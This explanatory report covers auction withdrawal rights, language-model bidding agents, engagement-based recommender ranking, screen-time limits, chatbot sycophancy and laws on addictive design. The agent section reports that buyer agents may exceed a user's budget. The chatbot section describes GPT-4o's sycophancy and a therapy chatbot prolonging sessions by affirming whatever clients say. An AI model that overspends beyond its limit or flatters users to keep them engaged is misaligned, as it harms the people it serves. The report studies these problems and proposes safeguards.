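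German courts had reached a similar result under earlier law. In November 2004 the Bundesgerichtshof ruled that a buyer who had won a bracelet on eBay could withdraw from the purchase. Under the German civil code, an auction sale becomes binding when the auctioneer accepts a bid. In the judgment, reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe, the court found that no auctioneer accepts bids on eBay and that buyer and seller make an ordinary contract. The auction exception to the right of withdrawal therefore did not apply. Austria had worded its exception more broadly, so Austrian consumers did not have the same right at the time.

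The right covers only some purchases on auction sites. In its *Urteil vom 10. Dezember 2014* (2014), the Bundesgerichtshof held that the law on distance sales applies only when a business sells to a consumer. A person who overpays a private seller for a used camera therefore cannot rely on the right.

Sellers object that revocable bids invite careless bidding. If a stranger bids $130 for the camera, beats Ruth and then withdraws, Ruth may already have bought another one, and the seller has to start again. eBay gave similar reasons for removing its American cancellation button. Sellers would face this problem even if everyone bid carefully, because being able to back out justifies a higher bid. Suppose a coat is equally likely to be worth $140 or $60 to a buyer, and she can't tell which from the photographs. If the sale is final, she should bid up to its average value of $100. If she can return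 it for $10 in postage, she should bid up to $130. At that price she is equally likely to gain $10 by keeping the coat or lose $10 by returning it.

Her higher bid is rational, but it is a worse measure of what the coat is worth to her, and the seller gets the coat back half the time. What she keeps is better evidence, so when buyers have a right to withdraw, a tester should look at completed purchases, while allowing for buyers who regret a purchase but never get round to returning it. A newer provision, in Better Regulation's *Article 11a Exercise of the right of withdrawal from distance contracts* (2023), may help these buyers by requiring online traders to provide a prominent function labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear.

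A platform could find out how often people use the cooling-off right to undo overbidding by comparing return rates for auctions and fixed-price sales of the same goods by the same traders. If auction buyers returned more, and returned mostly items that had cost more than the fixed price, the right would be correcting some of their mistakes.

### Letting software hold the limit

A sniping service can submit a buyer's maximum without raising it in response to a rival's bid, but it can't check whether that maximum was sensible. An AI agent could also look up other prices, estimate an item's value and choose the bid. Whether it should do so depends on how well it bids and whether it stays within the user's limit.

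Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, told five language models how much to value each item and instructed them to maximise profit. In second-price auctions, where people tend to bid too much, most of the models that erred bid too little. GPT-4o's bids missed the best bid by an average of 8.7 percent of the average value, while those of GPT-5-mini, a newer model that reasons at length before answering, missed by only 0.2 percent. When an agent bids too low, its user avoids overpaying but misses some items she would have been glad to buy.

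Zhu and colleagues found that many of the plans written by four older models used first-price auction reasoning, in which the model tries to bid just below its value to keep a profit margin. All four bid closer to their values in an ascending clock auction. They also did so when told that the bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what she pays. This short statement cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95 in auctions with values up to $49. The models' explanations did not show a matching improvement in understanding, so a user should judge an agent by its bids and not by how well it describes its strategy.

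Newer models made almost no errors under the standard description. But when the researchers described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's bids differed from its value by $8.70 on average. In many of those auctions, it mistook the rules for those of a first-price auction and correctly worked out the best bid under those rules. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. A developer should therefore test an agent on the exact wording used by the site where it will bid.

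The winner's curse was more persistent. Shah and colleagues had GPT-4o bid for items worth the same to every bidder, and gave each bidder an estimate of that value that could be too high or too low.

| Bidders | Winner's average profit, first-price | Winners who made a profit, first-price | Winner's average profit, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −$2.54 | 24% | $1.30 |
| 5 | −$4.40 | 6% | $0.07 |
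| 6 | −$5.46 | 4% | −$2.82 |
| 7 | −$5.55 | 0% | −$2.83 |

Losses grew with the number of rivals, as in experiments with people. GPT-5-mini also made substantial errors in common-value auctions, although it had bid almost perfectly when it knew its value. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the agents people use now may do better. But a developer who tests an agent only with known values could miss the winner's curse. Repetition may not correct an agent's errors either, since GPT-4o showed no sign of learning over 15 rounds of private-value auctions in which it saw earlier results.

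Some errors come from how developers run a model. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti and Hoseini (2026) gave six small reasoning models the estimated chance of winning at each possible bid, based partly on eBay closing prices, and compared them with an exact calculator. Cutting the models' reasoning short lost much of its benefit. When allowed up to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) to finish, five of the six achieved 91 to 100 percent of the calculator's advantage over a model that did not reason. A developer with reliable estimates could use the calculator for the bid and leave the language model to find the item and ask what the user wants.

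An agent may also ignore the limit it was given. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which had buyer and seller agents negotiate the sale of 100 real products, warns that buyer agents may exceed the user's budget and complete purchases she can't afford. The simplest safeguard is to enforce the limit outside the model, for example with a payment card that declines anything above $100. This would stop the agent from spending more than Ruth had decided on, even if it misjudged the camera's value.

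Agents also respond to an auction's ending rule. In Shah and colleagues' imitation of eBay, the decisive bid came in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a hard close and in 2 of 30 with a soft close. The closing rule would therefore still matter if everyone had an agent.

eBay now restricts such agents. From 20 February 2026 its user agreement has forbidden "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" and any automated process that tries to place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission (Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* compares the old and new wording). The previous version already banned automated tools in general, so the wording seems to cover sniping services that lack permission too. E-Commerce Times' *eBay Passes on Agentic Shopping* confirms that AI systems can still use the site with prior approval. The ban presumably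 spares OpenAI's Operator agent, which eBay has helped to trial, according to EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents*.

Human review can prevent an agent from buying the wrong item or spending too much, but its value depends on when it happens. If Ruth approves the camera and a $100 maximum the day before, she can decide calmly and let the software carry out her decision. She is back to deciding under the pressure of bidding against Samir if the agent asks her to approve each new bid in the last minute.

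## Changing what AI systems are trained on and how people can limit them

If a designer removes autoplay from a video app, the ranking system may learn to pick videos that keep people tapping "next". Training on the same signal can undo changes to the interface in this way, so it is better to change the signal first.

### Asking people what they valued

As an alternative to relying on engagement, platforms can ask users what they think of the content they see. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual posts or videos. A platform asks a small random sample of users a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. It then ranks content using both the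 predicted answers and predicted clicks. Because the sample is random, people who click on everything do not dominate it.

The predictions are weak. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so a post predicted to score one standard deviation above average can be expected to score only about 0.2 standard deviations above it. The wording of the question also matters. Workshop participants found that almost any post counts as worth someone's time, and YouTube has used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to spread out the answers.

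Asking people about a video straight after they watch it is also too early to detect regret. Some platforms wait until the start of the next session to ask about the previous one, which gives people time to reflect but misses anyone who was unhappy enough not to come back.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video platform that trained its ranking system on users' questionnaire answers. In a seven-day randomised test, satisfaction and viewing time both rose, so the two need not conflict. But a week is too short to show whether people stayed happier, and a questionnaire was used both to train the system and to measure its success.

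### Return visits and controls

A platform can also train on whether people come back weeks later, on the theory that they return to what serves them. Pinterest tried a version of this from April to June 2025 with about 12 million users in each group. According to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), the company ranked images partly by whether users would later revisit them. Clicks on revisited images rose by about 1 percent and total time by 0.39 percent, but the number of people spending time on the site hardly changed.

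As on eBay, return visits can make users seem better or worse off than they are. Habit can bring people back to an app they would rather use less, while a user may leave a job site because she has found a job. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes an experiment on the job site Wantedly Visit that counted people as lost if they had been active beforehand but never visited during the four-week test. A designer who trained a system on that measure would need to separate users who left satisfied from those who left disappointed.

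Controls such as a "see less like this" button let people state a preference directly. On most platforms only a few percent of users use them, and Facebook found that negative reactions were about 0.5 percent as common as positive ones. This rare negative feedback is still informative. When Facebook used signals such as clicks on the X in a post's corner to predict what people would dislike, "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3 percent and inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10 percent.

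### Separating impulse from deliberate use

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to extract more from return visits by looking at their timing. They assume that a session can bring someone back in two ways. An impulse to return fades quickly, while the pull of something useful lasts. The rate at which a user visits at time t is then

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

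where μ is her background rate and the sum runs over her past sessions, at times t′. For each session, α₁ is the expected number of extra visits that it triggers through impulse and α₂ the number that it triggers through usefulness. The β terms set how fast each effect fades, and the model requires β₁ to be larger than β₂.

Two sessions can bring a user back equally often but leave different traces when time is measured in days and β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, as in the simulations.

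| Session | Extra visits within a day | Extra visits later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly clickbait (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Mostly useful (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4) | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.5 |

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, enough data on visits will recover both effects. The system can then rank items by usefulness alone. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's goals. The two results are consistent because Agarwal and colleagues also rely on the assumption about fading.

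The method depends on that assumption because it cannot tell the two effects apart when they fade at the same speed. Agarwal and colleagues also say that they do not model long-term addiction. The people a designer most needs to identify may therefore look like satisfied customers. All the evidence comes from simulated data. One test used more than a million sessions from a single simulated user, so a real platform would have to pool data from many similar people.

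### How hard to optimize

A better signal does not justify ranking by that signal alone. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) describe an author who ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix when it still posted DVDs, and returned it unwatched four months later. Their model gives each option an enrichment value u, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value v. The user picks the option with the highest λu + (1 − λ)v, where λ is the weight given to enrichment when choosing. In this invented example, λ is 0.4.

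| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Drama | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Scrolling another app | 2 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Studying for an exam | 12 | 1 | 5.4 |

If the user would otherwise scroll, recommending only the documentary sends her to the other app, where she gets 2, while recommending the drama gets her 7. If she would otherwise study, the drama leaves her 5 worse off, so the system does better to suggest nothing tempting. Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy in their model picks whatever most raises the expected enrichment of what the user goes on to consume. This policy beat both ranking by choices and ranking by enrichment alone on simulated users and real film ratings.

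A system can also withhold a recommendation when it is unsure. Uğurel and Yabe compare two rules for this. In their earlier restaurant example, the distant meal is worth $10 after travel costs and the nearby one $15. A rule that requires only a probable net benefit would allow the distant restaurant. A rule that caps expected regret at $3 would block it, because the user gives up $5 by going. Uğurel and Yabe tested the rules only in simulation, since nobody can observe what a real user would have done without the recommendation.

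### What reform cost the platforms

The platform experiments that Cunningham and colleagues collected show that the cost of a change depends on when the company measures it.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Viewing time down 0.5% after three weeks | Recovered and rose above the comparison group within three months |
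| YouTube stopped ranking by clicks alone and added viewing time (2012) | Clicks fell | More users stayed in the long run |
| Facebook removed some quality measures from a random group's ranking | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |

Platforms usually test a change for one or two weeks before launch. With tests that short, YouTube would have rejected a change that worked in the long run, and Facebook would have approved one that did not.

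Abandoning engagement-based ranking altogether reduces use much more. When researchers gave some users nearly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months. Retention, like time spent, is a business result, and none of these figures shows that anyone was better off. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually move measures of well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

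### Autoplay, breaks and defaults

As Kleinberg and colleagues argue, the effect of an interface depends on the content it presents. Autoplay may suit someone following a course of lectures and harm someone who stays up watching clips.

Breaks might even benefit the company. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a user whose interest declines during long sessions, so a well-timed pause can increase her long-run use. The model gives a reason to test breaks but doesn't show that they work. A company that timed breaks to maximise later engagement would also still be optimising for engagement.

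Default settings affect whether people use such limits, just as they affect whether people join retirement plans. An internal Meta document from 2021, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case, gives results for a feature that hid the number of likes on posts. When users had to turn it on themselves, 0.72 percent did, but 35 percent kept it on when Meta turned it on for them. Neither figure shows how many users wanted likes hidden, so a designer who needs to know should ask every user to choose.

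### The digital addiction experiment

The best evidence on letting people limit their own use comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). *Digital Addiction* defines addiction in economic rather than clinical terms, as a combination of habit, meaning that using an app today increases the desire to use it later, and poor self-control, meaning that people use it more than they would have chosen in advance.

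In the model, a person has a stock of habit s. Her use x adds to it, and next period's stock is ρ(s + x), with ρ between 0 and 1. In the moment, she also acts as if each unit of use were worth γ more than she thought beforehand. Habit alone need not harm her, since she may grow to like an app by learning to use it well. But when γ is above zero, habit makes overuse worse, because using the app more than she planned adds to the stock and makes her want to use it more later.

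To separate the two, the researchers ran two treatments at once on 1,933 American adults between March and July 2020. An app on each person's phone recorded use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these.

A random quarter of participants were offered $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Their use should have returned to normal when the payments stopped if habit had played no part.

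Independently, a random 60 percent of participants could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day and blocked the app once the limit was reached. Although nobody paid them to do so, 89 percent set limits tight enough to bind at some point, and 78 percent still had such limits in the final weeks. A person with a habit but no self-control problem would not need them, because she could stop on her own. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, and 58 percent would give up at least some money.

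Participants kept their limits for weeks, so they probably did not set them out of confusion or to please the experimenter, as people sometimes do with commitment devices. Those who set tighter limits also tended to report more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down.

The evidence that the limits help people is weaker than the evidence that people want them. About 12 of the 22 minutes cut by the limits moved to other apps on the same phone. The payments raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, while the limits raised it by 0.04, which could be due to chance. In the study's model, poor self-control accounts for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31 percent, once habits have had time to adjust. Over the 12 weeks, however, the measured effect of the limits fell to 19 minutes instead of growing as habits adjusted, perhaps because motivation faded.

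Individuals also differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction*, a later policy paper (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), estimates that poor self-control adds less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. A strict limit for everyone would therefore burden many people who do not need one.

Like a locked maximum bid, a voluntary limit helps only people who know they have a problem. Participants underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even after being reminded of their recent use. The researchers helped them set limits, whereas phone makers tend to put such tools deep in a menu and let users override them at once. Allcott and colleagues suggest regular prompts to set a limit, or default limits that people can change. Making people wait a few minutes for an override might also help, because they would be deciding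 about the near future rather than the present, and the temptation would have time to fade.

### Changes to chatbots since 2025

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. It also trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, directly against sycophancy. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a training signal. The average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In an early sample of live replies, sycophancy was 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users.

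This changes the training signal, but training and testing on similar scores can miss flattery that the scoring does not recognise. The live sample is better evidence because it covers what people actually asked, though it still measures the replies rather than what happened to the people who read them. A developer could learn more by asking users a week later whether the advice had helped, and keeping their answers out of training.

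In August 2025, OpenAI also began showing reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions. Its announcement gave no figures on whether they shorten conversations or leave people better off. Because users can dismiss these reminders immediately, the 22-minute effect of the phone limits is a poor guide to their effect. Reminders also don't change the chatbot's replies. Shirali points out that a therapy chatbot can prolong conversations by affirming whatever the client says, even if that delays progress. Someone who uses such a chatbot for 20 minutes a day would never see a reminder designed for long sessions.

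### Objections to relying on stated preferences

Survey answers are noisy, and they can be biased if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Engineers can correct for some of this. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) reports that adjusting for biased satisfaction labels improved viewing time, likes and other measures in seven-day tests, including when added to the questionnaire-trained system described earlier. These all measure behaviour, so they cannot confirm that the corrected labels are closer to what users want.

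Stated preferences can also be aspirational, as the unwatched DVD shows. Its owner did want to see the film at some point, since they later watched it on a 15-hour flight. Anwar and colleagues assume only that ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do, which is easier to defend than treating ratings as the truth.

A third difficulty is that both users and companies can game these measures. Groups of users report or block posts to bury views they dislike, and platforms respond by capping how much any one person's signals count. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try out survey wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a decision it already wanted to make. A company should therefore settle on the wording before it sees the results.

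Someone must also decide which of a user's conflicting preferences should count. Kleinberg and colleagues favour the deliberate ones, while Anwar and colleagues leave open what enrichment consists of. Voluntary limits avoid part of this problem because users decide for themselves. They still favour what a user wants when she sets the limit over what she wants later, which is a reason to allow overrides after a delay. Allcott and colleagues doubt that this approach suits adolescents, who may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them.

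The commercial objection is that a company that reforms alone may lose users to a competitor that does not. YouTube's experience suggests that some reforms pay for themselves, but others will not. When people used phone limits, half of the time they saved went to other apps. Students who stay on an app because their friends are there face a similar problem, which no single student can solve by leaving. Rules that bind every company could help with both problems.

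### The law on addictive design

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks from their design, including risks to mental well-being, and to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. In 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding, which TikTok can contest, that the platform's addictive design breached the Act. The EU's AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban could cover extreme cases of a chatbot pressing users to stay.

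In the United States, much of the pressure comes from lawsuits. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million. It was the first social media addiction case to reach trial, and thousands more were pending. The award is small for companies of this size, but a thousand such awards would total $6 billion. In the same month, a New Mexico jury awarded $375 million against Meta in the state attorney general's case over harm to young users' mental health.

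A verdict in one case does not settle the others. Platforms can invoke the constitutional protection of free speech and Section 230, a federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs reply that they are suing over engineering choices, not users' posts. *Gaming Addiction Litigation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell, discusses a suit that an Alabama mother filed in April 2026 against Roblox and Epic Games, the developer of Fortnite. It describes Section 230 as a weaker defence for video games because the developers build the disputed reward systems themselves. The same reasoning might apply to chatbots, since their replies come from the company's own model.

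States have also passed laws on particular features. New York's SAFE for Kids Act bars platforms from showing algorithmic feeds to under-18s without parental consent. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

Allcott and colleagues propose calling a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would rather not have it when choosing in advance, and merely engaging if they would be glad to have it tomorrow. This test is narrower than a ban on features that hold people's attention, which would cover good films as well as bad feeds. A court or a company could ask users directly whether they would want a feature tomorrow.

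### An evaluation plan for a video app

Suppose a short-video company plans to rank clips partly by users' predicted answers to "Was this worth your time?" and to turn autoplay off by default. The company wants to know whether these changes will make users better off.

1. **Keep the welfare measure out of training.** The day after a session, the company asks a random sample whether they wish they had spent less time on the app. A separate team holds the answers. Nobody uses them to train the ranking or to choose between candidate versions, because selecting the version with the best score would inflate that score.
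2. **Randomise, and wait.** The company assigns people at random to the old or the new version for six months, and keeps a small group on the old version for two years. It sends the question by email as well, so that people who have stopped opening the app can answer.
3. **Sample the heaviest users separately.** The company picks out the heaviest tenth by their use before the test, since the change may affect how much they use the app afterwards.
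4. **Offer a choice in advance.** At the end, it asks people in both groups which version they want for the following month and gives it to them, after letting each person try both for a week.

If 40 percent of users wish they had spent less time, the company needs about 9,400 survey answers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 38 percent. Only about 940 of those would come from the heaviest tenth of users, enough to detect a change of roughly 6 points or more. The company should therefore collect another 9,400 answers per group from heavy users alone. If one person in five replies, it would have to ask 47,000 heavy users in each group.

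Separate results matter because an average can hide harm. The overall share of users with regrets could fall from 40 to 38 percent while the share among the heaviest tenth of users rose from 55 to 60 percent. The company should also ask some volunteers to share their phones' screen-time records, to check whether the time people save goes to a similar app.

Before the test begins, the company writes down that the new version fails if regret does not fall by at least 2 points overall, or if it rises among the heaviest users. Suppose that after six months predicted satisfaction is up by 5 percent and viewing time by 1 percent, but 40 percent of users still wish they had spent less time on the app. An ordinary launch review would approve the new version, but under this plan it has failed, most likely because the ranking finds clips that people rate highly without making them any happier about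 the time they spent.
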